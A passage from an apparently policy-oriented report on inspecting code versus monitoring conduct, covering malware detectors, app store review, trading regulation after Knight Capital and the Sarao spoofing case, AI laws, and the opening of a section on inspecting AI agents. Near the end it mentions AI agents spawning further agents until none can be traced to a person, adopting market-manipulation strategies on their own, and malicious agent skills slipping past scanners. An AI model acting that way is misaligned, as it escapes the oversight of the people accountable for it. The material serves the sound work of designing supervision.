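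Variation can itself be evidence of malware. Harmless programs used different file names on different machines but usually reused the same names when run again on the same machine, whereas malware often changed them. Avllazagaj and colleagues suggest that a detector with records from many machines could treat unusual variation in the files a program creates as a sign of malware. A supervisor would need more than one record of each program to do this.

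### Labels that come from antivirus products

Researchers with tens of thousands of files usually rely on antivirus products to decide which are malicious. Kaya and colleagues counted a file as malware if more than five products flagged it. Joyce and colleagues required at least five products from unrelated companies, counted a file as harmless only if no product flagged it after 30 days or more, and discarded the rest.

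Wrong labels in training data can cause a detector to misjudge similar programs. Six of the 19 Roblox programs in Kaya's training data were labelled "malware" because enough products had flagged them by mistake. The detector then gave high suspicion scores to Roblox programs in the test, none of which had that label.

Mistakes in the training labels were probably a minor cause of the low detection rates. Kaya and colleagues compared their training labels with more recent ones and found that 97% to 98% were the same. Replacing the yes-or-no labels for uncertain files with intermediate values raised the detection rate by about 1 percentage point for one model and 6 for another.

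This comparison cannot reveal malware that every product still misses. Such a file is labelled "harmless", so a detector that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm. The labels therefore favour detectors that make the same mistakes as existing products. Dambra and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking their harmless files from fresh installations of well-known software. But, as in the RPHunter experiments, their harmless and malicious files then came from different sources, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

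### Which detectors age faster?

Malware changes over time, so a detector trained on last year's files gradually gets worse. Researchers call this concept drift. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), the main causes are changes within existing families, such as new functions, new disguises and adaptations to other systems. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) measures drift by checking whether the features that distinguish malware in one period still do so in the next. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that drift is hard to study because a file's creation date is usually unknown. Researchers often use the date it first appeared in a public collection instead.

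In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) compared how the performance of code-based and behaviour-based detectors changes over time. They trained the detectors on files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on files from each of the next 12 months. For the behavioural detector, they gave a language model, Gemini 3, the sandbox reports of 4,307 malware files and asked it to write rules describing the suspicious actions. It wrote about 14,000 rules, and the researchers kept the roughly 8,600 that worked properly and did not match any of 7,006 harmless files.

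The filtering was necessary because the language model, when it classified reports directly, caught 96% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. It flagged one program for changing the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on this behaviour matched 2.3% of the harmless files, so the researchers discarded it. The finished detector classified files that matched many different rules as malware and files that matched none as harmless, and used the language model to classify the cases in between.

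The static model was slightly better than the rules for the first eight months and then declined quickly. Its F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 within the year, while the rules held fairly steady. In the last two months, it missed about 15% of the malware even in families it had been trained on, while the rules missed 3% to 6%. It also missed more of the malware from new families than the rules did in 11 of the 12 months.

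| Detector | Malware caught, 12-month average | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static model | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static model, retrained every month | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behavioural rules with language model | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident (all three combined) | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident takes a majority vote of the static model, the rules and the language model's own reading of the sandbox report. Combining them helped because they failed on different files. The static model missed new families, while most of the malware the rules missed had a nearly empty sandbox report because it had detected the sandbox or crashed. This result supports using both kinds of evidence more strongly than the small gains in Dambra's main comparison do. It also fits Dambra's tests on new malware, where the combined model did best when its training data were balanced.

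Behavioural evidence alone did not prevent ageing. Neurlux, an earlier detector that learns directly from behavioural records, was slightly better than the rules for six months and then fell behind. Saul and colleagues think the rules lasted because a language model has general knowledge. That knowledge includes the fact that Spotify is a music service, for example, so the model is unlikely to treat the name as a sign of malware.

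The language model may also have benefited from hindsight, because its training data ran to January 2025 and the malware in the test dated from 2019 and 2020. The data could therefore have included information about how malware developed during the test year. To check whether the model had memorised the files, Saul and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9% of it, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. But the new rules were also based on malware from 2026, so the check does not show whether rules written today would still work a year from now.

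Retraining is the usual remedy for ageing. Adding 1% of each month's files to the training data kept the static model's detection rate close to Trident's, but experts have to label those files every month. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage with Semantic Consistency* (2026) describes methods that take less work, such as retraining on a mixture of typical and unusual samples. Saul and colleagues expect AI tools to let attackers launch more malware campaigns, and more sophisticated ones. If these tools also make new variants easier to produce, static models may need retraining more often.

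Trident avoids monthly retraining, but it needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more. It was also trained and tested on sandbox reports, as Kaya's detectors were when they caught 95%. Nobody has yet shown how well its rules work on records from real machines.

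## What do app stores catch before publication, and what only afterwards?

An app store is in a better position than the antivirus vendors whose malware classifiers did so badly on real machines, because it receives every program before anybody can install it from the store, can refuse it, and has a record of the developer. Apple and Google each reject more than a million submissions a year because of problems they find in the submitted version. They find other harmful apps only after publication, because the app changed later or did nothing suspicious during the review. In the Chrome Web Store, Google's store for browser extensions, malware typically stayed up for about nine months.

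### Before an app goes on sale

Suppose a developer wants to sell a calculator app in Apple's App Store:

1. The developer applies for an account. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 138,000 such applications in 2025. A successful applicant signs the app with a certificate, so that Apple can trace any malware back to the account.
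2. The developer uploads the app. Software checks that it contains no known malware and does not use private APIs, which are functions of the phone's system that Apple keeps for itself, according to TechRadar's *Apple says it blocked nearly two million malicious or insecure iOS apps*.
3. A tool called Mercury examines the app by static and dynamic analysis, meaning that it reads the code and also runs it. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) says that this helps Apple find hidden code.
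4. A human reviewer compares the app with its description and screenshots, and checks that it does not ask for sensitive data it has no need for. Apple's *About App Store security* says that this applies to updates as well as new apps.

A US federal court examined this process closely when the games company Epic sued Apple for the right to open a rival store on the iPhone. Its ruling, *Epic v Apple Order* (2021), found human review useful mainly against apps that trick people. An iPhone asks its owner before an app can open the photo library, but an owner who thinks the app is a dating service may agree, and the app could then encrypt the photos and demand a ransom. A reviewer can ask why a calculator needs access to photos. Apple's reviewers had also found new kinds of threat that the automatic tools missed, since those tools look for signs of past attacks.

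Reviewers have little time, though, so an app that behaves well for its first hour is likely to pass. MacRumors reported that at the time of the trial, Apple had 500 reviewers for about 100,000 submissions a week. That is 12 minutes per submission in a 40-hour week. By 2025 the average had risen to about 175,000 a week.

Google relies more on automatic checks. As Google described the process in 2020, a "risk engine" examines the developer's account, including its history, billing details and devices. Another program then analyses the app's code and runs the app. Google publishes the app if the result is clearly safe, blocks it if the result is clearly harmful, and sends unclear cases to human analysts. Google now says that it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. It also sends samples to outside security firms, which return their own scan results, according to the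 App Defense Alliance's *Malware Mitigation*.

| Evidence | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Code, without running it | Scan for known malware and private APIs; static analysis | Signatures of known harmful apps; static analysis; comparison with other apps |
| A test run | Dynamic analysis | Dynamic analysis, partly to find apps that download code or depend on a server |
| Account history | Screening of new developers; closure of fraudulent accounts | Risk engine; links to developers of known harmful apps |
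| Human judgement | Every submission | Submissions that the automatic checks find suspicious |

Google also requires developers with new personal accounts to test an app with other people before publishing it. The rule as announced called for at least 20 testers over two weeks, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Play Store is making a big upgrade to fight malware*. This delays honest beginners as much as fraudsters who open a new account for every app.

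### After publication

Google rechecks apps that are already in its store, and its Play Protect service checks them again on the phone. According to Google's *On-device protections*, when somebody installs an app from elsewhere, such as a website, Play Protect compares it with known malware and uses a learned model on the phone to look for suspicious features. If it does not recognise the app, it can ask the user's permission to send data from the app to Google for a scan of the code. It then scans every app on the phone daily, wherever it came from.

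Much of this is static inspection repeated after release. The daily scan can catch an app that has not changed and has not yet done anything harmful, because Google has learned since the previous day's scan that the app is malware. Google's systems also use behaviour to find apps that interfere with other apps, share personal data without permission or contact malicious websites.

Apple relies partly on its customers to catch apps that hide their behaviour throughout app review. People who have a bad experience with such an app can complain in a customer review or report it to Apple. In dangerous cases, Apple removes the app from the store immediately and can notify people who downloaded it.

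### What the companies' figures can show

Both companies publish yearly counts of what they caught. Apple's 2024 figures come from *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | over 7.7 million | over 9.1 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | over 1.9 million | over 2 million |
| Apple: of these, rejected for hidden features | over 43,000 | over 22,000 |
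| Apple: apps removed because they changed after approval | over 17,000 | nearly 59,000 |
| Google: apps blocked before publication | 2.36 million | over 1.75 million |
| Google: developer accounts banned | over 158,000 | over 80,000 |
| Google: new malicious apps found outside its store | over 13 million | over 27 million |

These numbers are impressive, but they count only the cases that the companies caught. Calculating a detection rate also requires the number they missed. Google reported catching 1.75 million bad apps before publication in 2025. If it missed another 10,000, it caught more than 99% of the total, but if it missed a million, it caught about 64%.

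A rise or fall in the number of blocked apps from one year to the next has several possible explanations. Google takes the recent fall as a sign that its defences discourage bad developers, and that may be right. But Google also introduced checks that warn developers about common mistakes before they submit an app, which would reduce the count even if the number of criminals stayed the same. Some criminals may also have moved elsewhere. In its review of 2024, Google reported that for major malware families linked to financial fraud, more than 95% of installations came from sources such as browsers and messaging apps. It is also possible that Google's app screening missed more bad apps. Apple had a similar fall in 2022, when it closed 428,000 developer accounts, down from 802,000 the year before. TechRadar attributed this mostly to stricter automatic screening, not to a decline in malicious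 users.

Google counted over 5 million malicious apps outside its store in 2023, then 13 million, then 27 million. More scanning probably explains part of the increase. The code scan that found these apps was new in 2023, and Google's Play Protect went from scanning 200 billion apps a day in 2024 to 350 billion in 2025 (counting the same app again on every phone).

Apple's count of apps that changed after approval more than tripled in a year when submissions rose by only 18%, so the growth in submissions cannot explain the increase. Rejections for hidden features fell by about half that year. Fraudsters may have stopped hiding features in the version they submitted and begun adding them later, or Apple's reviewers may have missed more hidden features, which the company found only after release. The counts fit both explanations, but the second would reflect worse on Apple's review.

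App stores also reject and remove apps for many reasons unrelated to malware. In Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the most common reason for rejection was "performance", with about 1.35 million cases, compared with about 151,000 for "safety". Apple removed nearly 167,000 apps, about 72,000 of them in a clean-up of outdated apps.

Outsiders usually cannot see why an app was removed. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) examines 870,514 Google Play apps that earlier researchers had looked up twice. By the second look, 56% had disappeared. Presumably some developers had lost interest and Google had removed other apps, but the data do not distinguish the two cases. Apps still in the store counted as good, including bad ones that Google had not yet caught. The paper tests three automatic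 methods of finding such mislabeled apps, but discarding the suspects did not improve a model that predicts removals.

### How long harmful programs stayed up

Security researchers got a test app through Google's review in 2012, and others got one through Apple's in 2013. Later studies have measured how long real harmful programs remained available.

*A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps* (Shen, Vervier and Stringhini, 2021) found that harmful apps stayed on Google Play for an average of 77 days, compared with 34 days on other Android stores. The study used records collected in 2019 and early 2020 from 11.7 million devices with a Norton security product. It counted an app as harmful if at least four antivirus products flagged it, which includes apps that are merely a nuisance.

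This does not necessarily mean that Google was slower than its rivals. Shen and colleagues had no data from inside the stores, so they measured the time between the first and last installation of each app on the devices they monitored. An app with few installations would seem short-lived, and smaller stores probably have more such apps. For the same reason, the true averages are probably higher than 77 and 34 days.

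Better data exist for the Chrome Web Store, because Google labels the extensions it takes down with a reason. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) followed 366,617 extensions for four years. The median lifetime of malware was 282 days. Of the extensions Google took down for any violation, it removed only 13% within a month, and 59% lasted more than a year.

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that over a similar period, malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days, counted from their last update to their removal. This underestimates how long an extension was harmful if it was already malicious before the update, and overestimates it if the extension began to misbehave later, on instructions from a server. The malicious extensions had 280 million users in total, counting a person once for each extension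 installed.

Google replied that less than 1% of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store*. This is consistent with the study, since 1% of the roughly 124,000 extensions in the store in early 2023 would be more than 1,200. Malicious extensions also had more users on average than harmless ones (27,000 against 11,000).

Time in the store is only a rough guide to harm. One group of about 1,200 near-identical extensions, which replaced the page that opens in a new tab, stayed in the store for two months at most but gained over 150 million users. Google labelled nearly all of them minor violations. The labels are not very reliable, since Moreno and colleagues found almost identical extensions that Google had labelled differently, as malware, a policy violation and a minor violation.

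Users gave little warning of malicious extensions. Hsu and colleagues found that about half of these extensions had no ratings, and that the rest had a median rating of almost five stars out of five, the same as harmless ones. People can complain about an extension that crashes, but they may never notice one that records which websites they visit.

Antivirus products did not help much either. Of 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled as malware, 95% were missing from VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, and another 3% were listed there but no product had flagged them. Google's review was slow, but it found a lot of malware that the antivirus industry had not.

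### Approval covers one version at one moment

A calculator app can pass review and turn into a gambling app a few days later. The developer may send an update with new code, or the app may download new code itself. The reviewed code may also already contain the gambling functions, which the developer's server switches on after review. The court in the Epic case found that Apple had "limited ability" to stop apps that change their behaviour after review, although the evidence seemed to predate Apple's use of dynamic analysis.

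Changing apps after approval may have been the main form of fraud that Apple found in its store in 2025. Apple removed about 90,600 apps for fraud that year. If that total includes all 59,000 apps that changed after approval, they made up about two thirds of it, compared with a little under half in 2024.

A very small change can make a harmless extension malicious. Hsu and colleagues describe two extensions with identical code, one malicious and one harmless. The harmless one lacked the permissions that the malicious part of the code needed to work. Adding a line or two to its list of permissions would have made it malicious as well.

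Marketplaces for agent skills have the same problem, because a skill can also change after somebody has approved it.

### Checking updates and banning downloaded code

Apple says it reviews every update. It rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025, and it uses AI to point reviewers to suspicious changes. This review matters because most people never choose to install an update. Apple counts about 47 billion automatic app updates a week, so a harmful update that passes review can reach a large number of phones before anybody else has looked at it. Reviewing updates cannot catch a change on the developer's server, because the developer does not submit that change to Apple.

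When a store finds a new bad program, it can also recheck the programs it has already published. In the Chrome Web Store, 86% of the rule-breaking extensions that Moreno and colleagues identified appeared after Google had already taken down something almost identical. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot tools with the same background code, three of which Google removed for violations, one at a time, about a month apart. A search for similar code would have found all nine at the time of the first removal. But somebody has to check the results, since criminals also copy honest programs. For instance, a search based on a fake version of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask could also return the real MetaMask, which should stay in the store.

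A store can require developers to submit all of a program's code for review, so that the program can't fetch new code later. Chrome's newer extension format, Manifest V3, has this rule. Inspectors can then read the whole program, but it can still be harmful. Of the extensions Google had removed as malware, 40% already used Manifest V3. A server can also still send data that determines which part of the submitted code runs.

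### Checking who the developer is

Developers who publish malicious programs tend to do so repeatedly. Hsu and colleagues found that developers with at least one malicious extension had published almost five on average, and 30 developers had more than 100 each. An account's history is therefore useful evidence about a new program before anybody has read its code. But if accounts are easy to open, a banned developer can open another, as the creators of scam tokens do on Ethereum. Identity checks are meant to make this harder.

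Google already verifies developers in its own store and planned to open verification in 2026 to those who distribute Android apps elsewhere. Students and hobbyists will be able to share apps with a limited number of devices without full verification. Verification does not prevent a developer with a clean record from later distributing harmful apps, or a criminal from using somebody else's identity.

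It also works only if the store acts on what it knows. Moreno and colleagues found that Google had taken down more than one extension from each of 6,156 developers. Google's policy is to suspend repeat offenders, but 663 of these developers still had a rule-breaking extension in the store when the study ended.

### Removing apps from people's devices

Removing an app from the store does not remove it from phones where it is already installed. Norton's product could only warn its users, because Android does not let an ordinary security app delete other apps. Shen and colleagues found that harmful apps stayed on phones for more than 20 days on average after the product detected them. Some moved to new phones when their owners transferred their apps, and stayed there for another 93 days on average.

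Google has more power over the phone than Norton does. Play Protect automatically deletes the most harmful apps, disables less harmful ones, and can withdraw an app's permission to use things like the camera. Chrome has also disabled known malware automatically since version 117. Remote removal limits the harm once somebody has identified the app, but it cannot recover a stolen password, and a mistaken removal affects everybody who uses the app.

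### Developers whose apps were wrongly removed

In the Epic case, the court accepted that Apple's review causes delays and mistaken rejections. Developers also complained that the rules were unclear and that Apple applied them inconsistently. The former head of App Review testified that the error rate was around 15% in 2015, which the court called relatively small. The ruling does not specify whether this rate covers bad apps that Apple approved, good apps that it rejected, or both. If 15% of all decisions were wrong, 100,000 submissions a week would lead to 15,000 mistakes a week.

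Apple's figures on appeals are more recent, but they are not a direct measure of mistakes either:

| Apple's action in 2025 | Total | Appeals | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an app | 166,899 | 26,305 | 423 |
| Closed a developer's account | 193,035 | 10,127 | 499 |

Apple restored 1.6% of the apps and 4.9% of the accounts whose developers appealed. Apple says most appeals fail because they come from developers it removed for fraud or other illegal activity. This is plausible, since a fraudster loses nothing by appealing. But Apple decides these appeals itself, so the figures don't measure how often its removals were wrong. Some developers with a good case may also have given up without appealing.

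Apple also approved about 387,000 submissions in 2025 after first rejecting them. Most of the developers may have fixed a real fault. Rejection delayed publication, whereas a developer who loses a published app also loses its income until Apple restores it. Google likewise promises to reinstate apps it removed by mistake. When Play Protect disables an app instead of deleting it, the user's data stay on the phone and the user can turn the app back on.

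## Have regulators asked to see the code or the record of conduct?

Financial regulators have mostly asked for the record of conduct. For more than a decade, they have supervised large numbers of trading algorithms, which buy and sell without anyone approving each order. In the United States, an attempt to open the algorithms' source code to routine inspection failed, but rules that make firms label, store and report their orders remain in force. Even so, in the two cases with the best public documentation, warning signs appeared early and nobody acted on them in time.

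### The attempt to open trading firms' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, futures and share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Two years later, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT.

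The proposal would have required firms to keep a repository of their trading code, with a record of who had changed it, when and why. According to JD Supra's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal*, CFTC staff could have obtained the code on request, without a vote by the commissioners. Algorithms would not have needed approval before their first trade. The proposal provided for static inspection after release, which staff might have used, for example, to investigate an unusual price movement.

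Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that a leak could give it to competitors. Several also told the CFTC that its staff would not understand the code, or that the agency lacked the resources to try. Many firms could not have supplied the code because they rented their software from vendors who did not share it. One vendor, TT, argued that tests should focus on a trading system's output, and that the CFTC could understand the technology without seeing the code.

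The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 so that staff would have needed the commissioners' approval to see the code, through either a subpoena or a new procedure called a "special call". The CFTC also pointed out that its employees could go to prison for disclosing trade secrets. Firms that used a vendor's software could have met some of the requirements by getting a certificate from the vendor and checking its accuracy, but they would still have been responsible for producing the code.

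The revision also covered records of the programs' behaviour. Participants at a CFTC meeting had said that code alone might not explain a trade, and that log files could help identify whether market data, a changed setting or a piece of code had triggered it. The CFTC therefore proposed that firms keep for five years the code, its change history and any logs they already produced. It sensibly defined "source code" to include settings and formulas, since a changed setting can alter a program's trades as much as a changed line of code.

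These changes did not satisfy the critics. FIA (2016), a futures industry association, reported that the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to approve the revision for comment. It said Christopher Giancarlo voted against it mainly because the CFTC could still get code without a subpoena. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016), described the special call as a way to streamline access to code.

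In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3 to 2 to withdraw its whole proposal on automated trading. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) ruled out requiring firms to hand over source code without a subpoena. Brian Quintenz, a commissioner in the majority, called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional". The withdrawal ended the plan for routine access, but the CFTC can still subpoena code as evidence in an investigation.

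In place of Regulation AT, the CFTC proposed three "risk principles", which became final in January 2021, according to Justia's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission January 11, 2021* (2021). Exchanges must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to every electronic order, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. All three principles concern what programs do to the market. Rostin Behnam, who voted against the change, complained that the principles ran to three sentences, compared with more than six pages for Regulation AT, and required nothing new of exchanges. As a recent example of what could go wrong, he cited autumn 2019, when message traffic in one futures market reportedly grew tenfold before the exchange raised its penalties and began to cut off repeat offenders.

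### Rules built on records

The European Union chose to supervise trading algorithms through labels and tests rather than access to code. Its financial markets law MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018, requires trading venues to have their members flag each order an algorithm generates and identify the algorithm and the person responsible. A supervisor can then collect all the orders from one algorithm, even if the firm runs 50 others through the same account. Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and limit its first live trades. They must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. A regulator may ask for a description of a trading strategy and its limits, but the law does not set up a general store of source code for regulators to read.

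In July 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows each order for shares or share options from its origin through every change, cancellation and trade. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The audit trail helps investigators reconstruct events, but it cannot stop a program while it is losing money, because reports are not due until the next morning.

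Choosing records of conduct over code did not avoid the problem of confidentiality, because records can leak too. Critics of the audit trail worried about a single database that held millions of people's trades and personal details, and in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

### Knight Capital: the right code on seven servers out of eight

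Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how SMARS failed.

SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the switch that had once turned it on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth.

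On August 1, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a counter. SMARS made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes. Knight's staff could not find the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

An inspector who read only the new code would probably have approved it, since it worked correctly on seven servers. A repository like the one in Regulation AT might have held the same correct version. The useful check was to compare the files on all eight servers, which requires no understanding of the code. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. A retest in 2005 could also have revealed the missing counter. The company with 10,000 payment agents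 could take the equivalent precaution by confirming that every copy is running the approved version.

Monitoring could have caught the error too. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

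After the market opened, an automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost at once. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block new orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so SMARS would have passed the limit within about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

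An SEC rule already required brokers to have controls to block erroneous orders and orders above a preset limit. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In that review, Knight mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, and did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

### Navinder Sarao: warnings in 2009, charges in 2015

Navinder Sarao traded futures from London, mainly the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. He made money partly by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them. Large sell orders make other traders expect the price to fall, so they sell. The spoofer can then buy cheaply, cancel the false orders and sell when the price recovers.

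Sarao, who later admitted the scheme, had programmers build tools for it. One program placed four to six large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer and moved them whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to fill them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) records that the program placed 19,888 orders, of which only 90 were even partly filled.

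The orders were very unusual. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) compares them with other traders' orders on 12 days:

| | Sarao's program | Other traders |
|---|---|---|
| Average order size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average changes per order | 161 | under 1 |
| Large orders cancelled without any trade | over 99% | under 49% |

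The CFTC chose these days as examples of Sarao's effect on prices, so the contrast may have been weaker on other days. Cancellation alone would also be a poor test, since honest traders cancel many large orders. But a monitor that combined the three measures could probably have flagged Sarao within a day. The exchange could have run such a monitor because every order carried a code that identified the trader, whereas other traders could see only the total at each price in the public order book.

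The Chicago Mercantile Exchange did notice Sarao. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015) describes several warnings. In March 2009, the exchange contacted Sarao about orders entered and cancelled before the market opened. On March 23, 2010, it told his broker about 1,613 error messages in five minutes, and the broker found that Sarao was using an automated program to delete huge numbers of orders. Sarao apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend how other traders behaved. On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, the exchange sent a written reminder that orders must be genuine.

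That day Sarao's program ran for more than four hours. At times its orders made up 20% to 29% of all visible sell orders, and the court found that Sarao had contributed to the imbalance that preceded the crash. Sarao was not the only cause of the crash, and had switched the program off at 1:40 pm, a minute before the steepest fall began. US authorities did not bring charges until February 2015, and Sarao was still trading that April.

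The delay was partly legal, because the specific US ban on spoofing took effect only in July 2011. But it also seems that nobody had analysed the records thoroughly enough. Hagens Berman, a law firm that represented a whistleblower, says the cases began with its client, who had spent hundreds of hours analysing data and other information. The firm has an interest in saying so, but if its account is right, an outsider found a pattern that the authorities had not pursued.

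An inspector could probably have found some of the scheme in Sarao's code before it made any trades. A function that cancels an order when the market gets close to it is suspicious, though Sarao offered an innocent explanation for orders placed away from the market price. A second program is harder to excuse. When other traders placed orders at the same price as Sarao's, it added one contract to his order, which sent the order to the back of the queue and made a trade less likely.

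The inspector would first have had to get the code. Sarao was not registered with the CFTC, and told a German exchange in 2010 that all orders were placed and deleted by hand. Having lied about using a program, he might also have withheld it from an inspector. He did place some of the false orders by hand, including about 800 for 2,000 contracts each. Those 800 brought in nearly $1.9 million, and there was no trading code behind them to inspect.

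Code would have been more useful once the trading record had raised suspicion, because spoofing depends on intent. The clearest evidence of intent came from Sarao's emails to programmers, including one in which he wrote of wanting to "spoof" the market down. The programs' design also suggested intent. Algorithm labels can also help connect code with conduct. From 2012, Sarao's broker recorded which program had placed each order, and LaBerta reports that one program placed over 99% of the layered orders and few other orders. MiFID II now requires such labels. The Consolidated Audit Trail would not have helped, since it does not cover futures.

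### Certifying smart contracts or reading the ledger

Regulators have considered both approaches for DeFi. In an April 2023 discussion paper, the French banking supervisor, the ACPR, suggested certifying smart contracts. A certificate would cover the security of the code, and possibly also the service it provides and how people govern it. Certification would warn users before they put money in, but only if inspectors found the flaws, which older free tools mostly failed to do. A certified contract may also become unsafe because of another contract it relies on, such as one that supplies prices.

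Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed "embedded supervision" in 2019. A supervisor would read firms' positions directly from the blockchain, rather than wait for reports, and check automatically whether the firms were following the rules. For example, if a lender must hold assets worth a certain share of its loans, the supervisor could calculate the ratio from the ledger at any time. This would save firms the cost of reporting and make false reports harder. But the ledger does not record who controls an account or whether assets held elsewhere really exist, so Auer's scheme still relies on courts and ordinary institutions. It is also better suited to gradual risks than to thefts, which are often complete by the time they appear on the ledger.

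Both ideas led to further study, but neither became a general requirement in MiCA, the EU's main crypto law. The European Commission sought a pilot study of embedded supervision on Ethereum in 2022, and French regulators continued to discuss certification with the industry. MiCA, which has applied in full since December 2024, mostly regulates companies that issue crypto-assets or provide related services, and it excludes fully decentralised services.

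AI agents make it harder to know whom to hold responsible. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, recommend that regulators first become able to identify agents and the people who deploy them. They warn that an agent can create further agents, until nobody can trace the one at fault back to a person. They also note that many legal claims, including fraud, depend on intent, which they argue AI agents do not have. In the Sarao case, investigators could read Sarao's emails to the programmers, but there may be no such emails when an agent adopts a similar strategy on its own.

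### What AI laws ask for

As of late 2026, AI laws mostly require developers to describe their precautions, test their models and report what goes wrong. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027, though the Illinois audit requirement starts a year later. All three apply to large developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act covers far more systems, with separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" uses such as hiring.

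| Law | Duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | Mainly tests and precautions |
| SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Conduct |
| RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Conduct |
| SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Depends on what the auditor examines |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Tests |
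| EU AI Act, most capable models | Document the model's design and training | Contents |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Report serious incidents | Conduct |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep logs and monitor the system after release | Conduct |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Give authorities the source code in some cases | Contents |

The last duty resembles the powers the CFTC still had after 2020. An authority can demand a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and tests and documents have proved insufficient. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them by up to 16 months.

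A published framework describes what a company intends to do, much like Knight's written account of its controls, which was incomplete and in places wrong. Illinois mainly adds an independent auditor, who could compare the description with the company's practice. The audit would be more valuable if the auditor checked which failures the controls do not cover, since Knight's own review failed on that point.

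Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident. They can help regulators and other developers prevent a repeat, but 72 hours is about 100 times as long as Knight's error lasted. To stop a fast failure, a developer or operator needs an automatic limit on what the system can do, like the one Knight's trading account lacked.

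## What can be learned about an AI agent by inspecting it before use?

Before an AI agent makes its first payment, an inspector can check that it has the kind of automatic limit that Knight's trading account lacked. The agent's limits and permissions determine the most damage it could do. It is much harder to predict what the agent will do within them, because its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which nobody can yet read reliably. Agent skills are readable, but the scanners that check them in bulk either miss many malicious skills or flag many harmless ones.

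### The parts of an agent

The payment agent has six parts that somebody could inspect:

| Part | Who can see it | Can a person read it? | What inspection can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the developer publishes them | No, they are billions of numbers | Is this the version the company approved? |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | The operator | Yes | Are the instructions clear, consistent and possible to follow? |
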